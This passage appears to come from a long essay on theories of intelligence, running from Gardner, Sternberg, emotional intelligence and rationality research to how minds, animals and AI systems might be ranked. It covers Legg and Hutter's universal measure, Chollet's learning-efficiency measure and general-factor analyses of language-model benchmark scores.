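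Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon published an article with the same title in 2006. They reported a large general factor, with substantial loadings for the linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests. The other tests had lower loadings, especially the bodily-kinesthetic ones. After the researchers removed the influence of g, the two tests of each intelligence still correlated in most domains, but weakly. So most of Gardner's intelligences, as measured by these tests, involve slightly more than g, and few of them are uncorrelated with it.

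The musical result doesn't rule out a weak link between musical ability and g. In a sample of 200, a correlation usually counts as significant only if it is above about 0.14, and when the observed correlation falls just short of that, the true one could be as high as about 0.27. But correlations as high as those Spearman found between pitch discrimination and school subjects look unlikely for adults in general.

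Riot IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*, a page by a company that sells an intelligence test, quotes Gardner as conceding that almost every ability test correlates at least a little with others. He thinks this is because nearly all the tests draw on language and logic, whatever they are supposed to measure, so a person who is good with words and logic does well on all of them. He made a similar objection to the 2006 article.

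That explanation doesn't fit Visser's results very well, because she included nonverbal measures in most of the domains. Gardner would prefer to watch people working with real materials. In Project Spectrum, a preschool programme he helped to lead, children took apart and reassembled a food grinder. This is probably a better test of mechanical skill than a page of diagrams. But to show that such skills are independent, someone would have to assess many of them in a large group and find that they do not correlate. Some researchers who used performance tasks have found several factors, but this does not establish independence, because factors can correlate with one another, as they do in Carroll's hierarchy.

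Perry Klein argues in *Multiplying the Problems of Intelligence by Eight* that a weak version of Gardner's theory would be uninteresting and a strong version lacks adequate support. If "relatively independent" allows sizeable correlations, Gardner's list differs from Carroll's mainly in which broad abilities it includes and in calling them intelligences. If the phrase means that the intelligences hardly correlate, the test results count against the claim for at least five of the eight. Klein seems right, but the weak version is still enough for the argument from many capacities.

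### Sternberg's creative and practical intelligence

Robert Sternberg, another American psychologist, divides intelligence into three kinds. Analytical intelligence is what conventional tests measure, creative intelligence is the ability to come up with new ideas, and practical intelligence is the ability to deal with everyday situations. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Theories of Multiple Intelligences* describes one of his creativity tests, in which people think up a caption for an untitled cartoon. Sternberg also has a separate theory of wisdom.

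According to Sternberg, practical intelligence consists largely of *tacit knowledge*, which people need to succeed at something but usually aren't taught. In a typical test, people read about a problem at work, such as a colleague who keeps missing deadlines, and rate several ways of handling it. They score well if their ratings resemble those of successful people in the field.

Striking evidence for practical intelligence comes from a 1985 study of five street vendors in Brazil, aged 9 to 15, by Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann. The researchers posed as customers and asked for totals and change, and the children got 98% of the answers right. When they were later given the same kind of sums on paper, they got 37% right. Five children is a very small sample, but the gap is large, and a school that tested them only on paper would have badly underestimated them. It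 isn't clear that they had a separate kind of intelligence, though, because they may have been using ordinary arithmetical ability in the one setting where they had practised it.

Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children in a Kenyan village on their knowledge of the herbal medicines that local people use against parasites. Children who knew more about the herbs tended to do worse on vocabulary tests. Sternberg's explanation is that families saw little use in schooling and that some children spent their time learning local skills instead. If so, the negative correlation mainly reflects how the children divided their time. A herb test measures knowledge, and people with the same ability to learn can know a lot about different things.

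Sternberg and his colleagues claimed in *Practical Intelligence in Everyday Life* that practical intelligence is distinct from g and predicts success at least as well. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, Linda Gottfredson (2003) replied that the theory's two main propositions are plausible only if one ignores a good deal of contrary evidence, and that its six main empirical claims depend on selective reporting. According to Riot IQ's summary, she also found the concept contradictory, because practical intelligence has to be specific to a context, like knowing how to get on in one company, and also general enough to count as an intelligence.

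Sternberg answered in the same journal that year. He argued that Gottfredson had isolated one part of his theory from a larger body of research, which included teaching experiments and studies in several cultures. In *Academic and practical intelligence*, which Sternberg co-wrote, Grigorenko et al. accept solid evidence that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in a variety of situations. They would add tests of practical intelligence to the conventional ones.

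His best evidence probably comes from a study of American college students, supported by the College Board, which owns the SAT admissions test. In 2006 he reported that SAT scores combined with his creative and practical measures predicted first-year grades about twice as accurately as SAT scores alone. But his factor analysis did not cleanly separate the three intelligences. The multiple-choice tests formed one factor, whether he had designed them to measure analytical, creative or practical ability. The tasks in which students had to produce something, such as a story or a solution to an everyday problem, formed others. The format of the test therefore seems to have mattered as much as the kind of intelligence.

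Gottfredson's objection is strong against the claim that a general practical intelligence exists alongside g. It is weaker against the modest claim that creative and practical tasks draw on skills that conventional tests leave out. The college results give that modest claim some support.

### Emotional intelligence

In 1990 the American psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer defined emotional intelligence as the ability to monitor one's own and other people's feelings, to tell them apart, and to use them to guide thought and action. Popular writers later extended the term to persistence, optimism and charm. Many questionnaires on emotional intelligence ask people to rate their own skill with emotions, which makes them closer to personality tests. Only performance tests, which set tasks with better and worse answers, can show whether such an ability exists.

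The best-known performance test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test. In one part, people look at photographs of faces and rate how strongly each face expresses different emotions. In another, they read about a situation and judge which responses would best improve someone's mood.

Carolyn MacCann and colleagues (2014) gave this test to 688 students, together with tests of five broad abilities, including fluid and crystallized intelligence. When they compared several statistical models of the scores, emotional intelligence fitted well as another broad ability under g, on the middle level of Carroll's hierarchy. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with 830 people and different tests, so the result is less likely to depend on one company's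 product.

After correction for measurement error, emotional intelligence correlates at around 0.6 with other broad abilities, so it shares roughly a third of its variation with any one of them. That overlap is far too large for emotional intelligence to be independent of g, but too small for it to be merely a duplicate of another ability. In *Overemphasized "g"*, Lazar Stankov counts it among the areas psychologists have neglected by concentrating on g.

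It's less clear that emotional intelligence is a single ability. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence*, a later statistical study, found that only emotion regulation, the skill of managing feelings, had enough reliable variation beyond general ability to justify its own score. After controlling for fluid intelligence and personality, skill at recognising emotions and skill at regulating them still helped predict students' grades and emotional engagement, but in opposite directions. If that holds up, combining the two skills into one score would lose useful information.

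The right answers on these tests are also hard to establish. The emotion in a face can't be calculated like a sum, so the designers use either the answers most people in a large sample gave or those of a panel of emotion researchers. Under the first method, someone who notices a trace of contempt that most people miss would lose marks for it. Knowing what to do is also only part of managing emotions, since a person who correctly picks "take a short walk" on the test might still shout at their children that evening.

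### Rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich claims that intelligence tests omit much of what makes thinking good. This is more unsettling than the omission of musical and emotional abilities, which are easy to describe as additions to intelligence. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he calls the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence "dysrationalia", his own term. By rationality he means having suitable goals, acting well in light of one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence.

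His main example is *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when they support one's own side. To test it, Stanovich and Richard West told one group of people in the United States that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the US authorities were considering banning it. They told a second group that Germany was considering banning the Ford Explorer, an American car with the same record.

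| | German car in the US | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| **Would ban its sale** | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| **Would keep it off the streets** | 73.7% | 39.2% |

The danger was the same in both versions, so the gap of 27 percentage points in the first row measures the bias, though perhaps not all of it is bias. Some participants may have felt that it wasn't their place to tell Germans what to ban. Whatever its cause, the gap was as large among participants above the median for intelligence as among those below.

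Stanovich and West found the same in students' opinions. They found a myside bias on 15 issues, and it was no smaller among students of higher ability on any of them. Smokers, for instance, were less willing than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Students are a fairly select group, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, but several of the correlations between ability and bias were zero.

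Other biases behave the same way. Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009), a blog post, quotes Stanovich and West's summary of seven studies in which many biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate) and the sunk-cost effect (sticking with a bad investment because of money already spent). But in a further experiment, Stanovich et al. found that more able people were better at avoiding some other biases, including denominator neglect (for example, preferring 9 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because nine is more than one) and belief bias (judging a logical argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

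Stanovich attributes the difference to whether people are told to set their beliefs aside. In a typical test of belief bias, the instructions tell participants to assume that the premises are true, however false they seem. Participants read that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does, and more intelligent people are better at following such an instruction. The people reading about the cars were given no instruction to set their loyalties aside.

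Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a much closer link. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had never been to college, which avoids some of the problem with student samples. The participants took ten tests of cognitive ability and three of rationality that entered the final analysis:

- In the *base-rate* task, a researcher picks one person at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men, and the description sounds like a stereotypical man. "Woman" is still the better answer unless the description fits men at least 249 times as often as it fits women, because there are 249 women for each man.
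- In the *conjunction* task, a description of Linda makes her sound like a feminist activist. Participants say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, since it includes every case of the second.
- In the *Wason selection task*, four cards read A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Participants choose two cards to turn over. The right ones are A and 7, because only an A with an odd number on its other side would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break it.

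Burgoyne and colleagues computed a factor for rationality from these three tasks and one for general intelligence from the other ten. The factors correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29% of their variation. When the researchers fixed the correlation at 1, the model fitted the data significantly worse. Rationality in their sense is therefore clearly correlated with g but not reducible to it.

Their measure of rationality was narrow, however. It mostly reflected the conjunction task, which had a loading of 0.86, while the Wason task had only 0.33. On average, participants solved 0.74 of the ten Wason problems, fewer than the 1.7 they would have got by picking two cards at random. The researchers also dropped a fourth task, on interpreting medical tests and similar evidence, because people who did better on everything else tended to give answers further from the correct one. They did not test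 myside bias. Weak correlations among the tasks would not surprise Stanovich. Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *Rationality vs. Intelligence* quotes a passage in which he expects rationality to consist of many styles and dispositions that no single type of question can assess.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in design. Burgoyne's participants saw both statements about Linda side by side, so an alert person could notice that one contains the other. Researchers can instead ask one group how likely it is that Linda is a bank teller and another group how likely it is that she is a feminist bank teller, so that nothing prompts anyone to compare the two. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, the conjunction effect and base-rate neglect are largely independent of intelligence in experiments of this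 second kind. Intelligence seems to help people much more with solving a problem than with noticing that there is one. Everyday life is usually more like the second design, since a voter reading about a scandal in their own party does not also read the same story about the other party.

A short quiz called the Cognitive Reflection Test tries to measure this habit of checking. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. Almost any adult can do the arithmetic, so the difficulty is in doubting the first answer. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that the quiz explained substantial differences in performance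 on other rationality tasks even after they controlled for intelligence. Researchers need this sort of evidence to show that a capacity can't be reduced to g, because the part separate from g predicts results on different tests.

Some researchers still think that rationality is little more than intelligence. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study suggesting that irrationality might just be another measure of low intelligence. The study gives reason to expect intelligence to correlate strongly with performance on many rationality tasks. But two abilities can share most of their genes and still differ, and a strong correlation on tasks with a clear right answer would not explain why more intelligent people were no less biased about the cars. Among the candidates that are plainly part of thinking well, avoiding myside bias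 seems most likely to be uncorrelated with g.

### Capacities that may not be performances

Other critics think that tests of any kind miss important capacities, such as bodily know-how, caring for someone, and being in a relationship.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is the case. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers slightly left, which brings the wheels back under the body. Few cyclists could state this rule, and someone who learned it from a book would still fall off. A written test could not capture the skill, but an examiner could watch people ride along a narrow plank and count how often they came off. Visser's results suggest that bodily know-how lies mostly outside g, but people can still measure it and rank one another by it, as they do in sport.

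Caring is harder to score because the motive is part of it. The American philosopher Nel Noddings argued in *Caring* (1984) that a carer gives full attention to another person's needs and is moved to act for that person's sake. Two nurses might comfort a frightened patient in the same way, one out of concern and the other to impress a supervisor. A test that measured only what they did would give them equal marks.

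The Vatican extended this kind of objection to intelligence as a whole in *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments published in January 2025. *Antiqua et nova* observes that AI researchers define intelligence by function, so a system counts as intelligent if it produces the results an intelligent person would. It argues that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. This faculty includes step-by-step reasoning and a direct grasp of truth. It depends on having a body and living among other people, and it seeks what is true and good. The note adds that people learn from an illness, from making up after a quarrel, or from a sunset in a way that a system that only processes data cannot.

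The note also raises the moral concern that if people equate intelligence with performing functions, they may come to value one another for the work they can do. An unconscious person can do no work but has the same dignity as anyone else.

One can accept all of this and still think that machines will surpass people at intellectual tasks. A machine that diagnosed illnesses more accurately than any doctor would have surpassed doctors at diagnosis, whether or not it grasped any truth. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine by its intellectual activities, so his definition depends only on what the machine can do. Psychologists take a similar approach to people. Gignac, in *Defining Intelligence*, notes broad agreement that human intelligence is a psychological construct, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer partly from behaviour. The Vatican departments acknowledge that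 AI often produces text and images with a speed and skill that rival or surpass those of humans. They disagree with Good largely about what should be called intelligence. The moral argument about what people are worth is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't address what machines will be able to do.

The functional reply is less convincing where people care who does something as well as how well it is done. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues compared answers from volunteer doctors and the chatbot ChatGPT to 195 medical questions from an online forum. Health professionals, who did not know which answers were which, rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. The chatbot's answers were about four times as long, which probably helped. But a patient may also want a doctor who is actually concerned about them, and a better-worded reply does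 not supply that. Whether a machine could surpass people here depends on whether "being concerned about someone" counts as one of Bostrom's domains of interest, which his definition leaves open.

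## Ranking different kinds of minds on one scale

Psychologists can rank people roughly by one number because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. That pattern may not hold when a person is compared with a bat or a computer program. A bat catches moths in the dark by listening to the echoes of its own calls, but it cannot learn to read. Whether such different minds can be ranked depends partly on the kind of ranking one wants.

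### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

A *total order* ranks every pair of members, so either one comes first or they tie. People's heights form a total order. A *partial order* leaves some pairs unranked.

Comparing minds ability by ability gives a partial order. One mind *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. If each is better at something, neither dominates, so the pair is unranked.

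Suppose three minds take tests of three abilities, each marked out of 100. The last three columns combine the marks in different ways:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 90 | 20 | 66.7 | 48 | 54.5 |
| **B** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **C** | 95 | 92 | 70 | 85.7 | 79.4 | 84.9 |

With equal weights, A beats B, and A stays ahead on a weighted average as long as ability 3 gets less than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%. If ability 3 gets most of the weight, B wins. B also wins on the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three marks multiplied together. One very low mark reduces it sharply. The geometric mean also treats the three abilities equally, so people who agree that all three matter equally can still disagree about who comes first.

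C dominates both A and B, so C comes first under any positive weights. We can establish dominance without a common unit, because we only need to know who did better at each task. Averaging a chess rating with a reading speed, however, requires deciding how many words per minute a rating point is worth.

The drawback is that dominance becomes rare as the list of abilities grows. If the abilities were unrelated and there were no ties, one mind in a random pair would dominate the other 1 time in 4 with three abilities, and 1 time in 512 with ten. Positive correlations make dominance more common, but a long enough list will usually include an ability at which the weaker mind is better.

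### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against a single scale roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. There is no privileged list of these kinds, and no privileged set of weights for them.
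4. So any single score for intelligence is arbitrary, because a different list or different weights would be about as reasonable and could give a different ranking.

The definition in the first premise is fairly standard in AI research, and some people who want a single scale start from nearly the same wording. The second premise is hard to deny. People do badly in most of the universe, and anyone moved to the deep sea or the middle of the sky would quickly fail at almost everything they planned to do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be unfair to call a language model unintelligent because it fails in a desert without a power supply, much as it would be unfair for a dolphin to blame us for doing poorly in the sea.

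For the third premise, they point to vision, which takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious way to measure it on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. Fluid and crystallized intelligence raise the same problem, since there is no set rule for how much accumulated knowledge equals a given ability to reason quickly about new problems.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be *strange intelligence*, which combines abilities far above ours with failures few humans would make, sometimes within the same field. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even the octopus has to move around, find food and mate, whereas AI systems share none of that history.

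They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for machines that are superhuman at some things and clearly deficient at others. She warns that people who expect AI to become just like us before it surpasses us may be caught off guard, because AI may never go through that stage. A chatbot would have to get worse at several things to match a normal human.

Image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, can give a completely wrong label to a picture that researchers have changed too slightly for people to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people do not notice. This finding weakens critics' claim that such errors prove the programs understand nothing. People also make visual errors, such as seeing two equal lines as unequal because of the arrowheads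 at their ends, but nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

When minds are ranked on a single scale, a mistake that no child would make seems to place a system below children. But if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the system has a gap, and a single success, such as a high score on an IQ test, shows only that it has a particular strength.

This is right about what an isolated result can prove, but some failures matter more than others. A single task at which a machine reliably does worse than humans refutes the claim that it dominates them on every task. A few such failures need not refute a claim about "virtually all" domains. For someone deciding whether to let a program drive a bus, a rare but bizarre mistake about what is on the road may outweigh everything else the program does well.

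### How much depends on the weights

The third premise seems true, since nobody has found a uniquely correct set of weights. But even if any single score is arbitrary, a ranking based on scores need not be, because different reasonable weights may put the same mind first.

In the example, people might disagree about exactly how much weight ability 3 should get but agree that it should get no more than 40%. All their weighted averages would then put A above B. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrow compared to us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They define general intelligence by its breadth, so this comes close to saying that people have more general intelligence than a chess program. That is very different from the view of the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who concludes that "smarter than humans"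 is meaningless.

The weights also matter less if abilities rise together. If every system that is good at one task is good at the rest, almost any weights will give the same order. There are some reasons to expect this of machines. One training method often works for many kinds of task, and a company that wants its program to replace an office worker has good reason to fix whatever the program does worst, since an assistant that can't read a calendar is not much use. But companies can also make money from specialized programs. How far the abilities of AI systems rise together is an empirical question, and the answer matters for any score that averages results on many benchmarks.

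### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The most ambitious attempt to avoid choosing weights arbitrarily is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is almost exactly the first premise of the argument against a single scale, and turns this definition into a formula that gives every agent a number.

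At each turn, their agent acts and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. A cleverer agent would also keep count of the results, in case the coins are biased. Many games and problems, including chess, can be written in this form.

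The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far;
- μ is an environment, and the sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1;
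- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it;
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. For a trillion random coin tosses, there is usually no program much shorter than the list itself.

The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent that collects a tenth of the possible reward in the 10-bit environment therefore adds about 100 times as much to its score as one that collects the whole reward in the 20-bit environment.

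Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58 as k goes from 1 to 5. Test makers count 10 as correct because it follows from a simpler rule. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for making this kind of guess.

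The measure does rank some agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low, since it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have paid off and usually repeats them scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge range of environments.

Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would do in complex environments. They suggest that people might not score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from our senses. The activities people care about, such as running a hospital, would presumably take very long programs to describe and so get almost no weight. No one can calculate a score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Legg and Hutter regard that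 as a problem for tests rather than for the definition.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Occam's razor is a rule about which explanation to believe, so someone can follow it and still think that success in a complicated environment, such as a hospital, matters more than success in a simple game.

Some weighting is unavoidable, however. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any two optimisation methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same, since for each problem that suits one method there is another that suits the other. Critics have cited the theorem against the idea of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply, because they do not count all environments equally. That is a good reply, but it means that their measure can rank agents only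 because of the weights.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. To define K, Legg and Hutter therefore have to pick a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program and has its own language.

Any reference machine can imitate any other with a translator program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes each K by a limited number of bits. That difference hardly matters for many purposes, but the formula turns each bit into a factor of two, so a 20-bit translator could change some weights by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if both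 machines were simple.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine, though it can't be built because no computer could perform its calculations. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the same agent can score close to zero on a different reference machine, where the best agent scores close to 1.

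Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. An environment could give a reward of 0 forever to any agent that starts by going left, and the maximum reward forever to any other. We can choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that always goes right scores at least 0.999. The new machine only has to make every other environment's program about ten bits longer than it was on the old one, because ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

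Leike and Hutter used a similar method to show that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They also proved that no agent dominates any other if every environment that a computer could simulate counts. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one agent forever after they first choose different actions and never rewards the other. Another environment does the reverse. Even a very stupid agent therefore does better than a smarter one in some environment.

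So no machine could dominate humans over *all* environments, but neither Good nor Bostrom claims that one will. Their definitions cover only activities and domains that interest humans, which makes the definitions human-centred but also possible to satisfy.

How damaging these results are depends on whether rigged environments should count. Nobody thinks less of a chess master because there could be a room where the master's favourite opening triggers an electric shock. Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, but they also report that nobody has managed to define a natural one. One attempt looked for machines that other machines can easily imitate, and it failed because the calculation never converges. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

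The most serious attempt to find privileged weights has therefore not succeeded, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's third premise. All sensible reference machines might still give the same order for most pairs of agents. Legg and Hutter found that the choice of machine had little effect on the order of their simple examples, as long as they used natural machines.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

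In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because engineers can produce skill at almost any task without building an intelligent system. They can program the solution in, as the makers of chess computers did, or give the system enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of the public getting access.

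Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical details, each task contributes

value of the task × (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls its scope. The difficulty of generalising is higher the more the final test differs from the practice. Prior knowledge is useful information built into the system before it starts, and experience is the useful new information it gets while learning.

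Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 0.8 at a task whose difficulty is 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8. If the task has a value of 1, the faster learner gets 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the slower one gets 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.4. The faster learner therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

Ranking minds by how efficiently they learn can reverse a ranking based on performance. A machine that had read almost everything ever written might surpass people at most intellectual work and still score below them, because it needed far more experience to get there. Someone worried about what machines will be able to do should probably care more about the skill they reach, although fast learning would matter a great deal in situations nobody had prepared them for.

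Chollet says that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". He includes those values explicitly in his formula and does not claim that his scale is neutral. He also assumes a fixed reference machine. He disagrees with Legg and Hutter about measuring all minds on one absolute scale, and thinks human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present.

He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Researchers who tested many people at running, swimming, sit-ups and throwing would expect the results to correlate, and could compute a general factor of fitness. But even a very fit person could not survive on Venus. In his view, human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page, which is similar to navigating a place. They do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for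 the *longest* route through the same sort of points. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, but have much more trouble with three and are practically helpless with four.

Even if people agreed to use human tasks, it would be unclear whether Chollet's measure captures all of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we call intelligence can be reduced to it. A physicist with forty years of experience may learn new skills more slowly than a bright student, yet most people would hesitate to call the student more intelligent for that reason alone.

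Chollet put his idea into practice with ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks of unfamiliar puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. A good measure of learning efficiency would need a wide range of tasks, and someone would again have to choose them.

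### Comparing animals

Biologists and psychologists have long faced the problem of comparing minds adapted to different ways of life. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have given cognitive tests to animals including mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, octopuses and bees. They often compare large-brained animals, such as apes, elephants, dolphins and crows, with smaller-brained ones, such as rats and pigeons.

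Some of the evidence favours a general ability. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reported a general factor in how cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, performed on a large battery of tasks, though it accounted for only a small part of the variation in each task. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species using published reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and learning from others. Species with many reports of one kind of behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, so the researchers could place the species roughly along one dimension.

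Other studies found less evidence for a single general factor. *A Modular Mind?*, an article about seven primate species, describes an experiment in which Schmitt and colleagues gave long-tailed macaques and olive baboons the same tests of physical and social understanding. The differences between the two species depended on the kind of task, and a single general factor could not explain them. The article also describes how Herrmann and colleagues tested children and chimpanzees in 15 areas and found that one factor was not enough to explain the differences between individual chimpanzees.

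A general factor among tamarins means that some tamarins do better than others across many tasks, but it does not put tamarins and humans on the same scale. Similarly, a correlation between running and swimming ability among people would not show whether a person is fitter than a dolphin. Reader's comparison does bear on differences between species, but the species are all primates, with similar bodies and senses, and he counted behaviours that people already regard as clever.

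Octopuses are hard to place on a single scale of intelligence because it is unclear whether their camouflage should count. An octopus can change the colour and texture of its skin within seconds to match the seabed. Chollet cites this as complex, adaptable behaviour that people don't recognise as intelligent because they cannot relate it to anything they do. A rule that excluded camouflage for being automatic, like blushing, might also exclude human vision, which works quickly and without deliberate effort.

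If camouflage and hunting by echo count, humans do not outperform octopuses and bats on every ability. Most people would still say that humans are more intelligent than either, and they have a fairly good reason. Humans can learn an enormous number of skills that their ancestors never needed, and they have used some of them to build sonar and make camouflage clothing. To rank a bat above a human, a weighting would have to count hunting by echo for more than language, mathematics, planning and toolmaking together. Bats and octopuses are much harder to rank against each other. The bat is better at interpreting echoes and the octopus at disguising itself, but neither has a broad enough range of abilities to come out ahead under most weightings.

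## The general factor in AI test scores

Psychologists compute a general factor from many people's scores on the same tests. Researchers can do the same with AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. They have mostly studied *large language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at law questions and programming, their scores form a positive manifold, and a general factor can summarise it. The stronger that factor is, the less the models' ranking depends on how much weight each benchmark gets.

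A general factor depends only on correlations between scores on different tasks, whereas "artificial general intelligence" usually refers to a level of ability. A group of very weak models could have a strong general factor, as long as the models that did best on one task also did best on the others.

### The first analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but one factor was not enough to explain the pattern, so they settled on three: comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such as solving mathematical problems) and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the three explained 82% of the variance.

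Correlations between these factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor would probably reappear one level up, as in Carroll's hierarchy. But models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text. If the training caused both differences, the same change can raise one ability and lower another.

The sample of 29 language models was very small for so many tests, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly. Many of the language models were also closely related, such as different sizes of GPT-3.

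Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slightly altered copies of others, so including them all would have been like counting the same person several times. The main analysis kept 591 models and used 12 tests.

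Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it, including fluid reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but that model did not work. Their final model had the general factor and one weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

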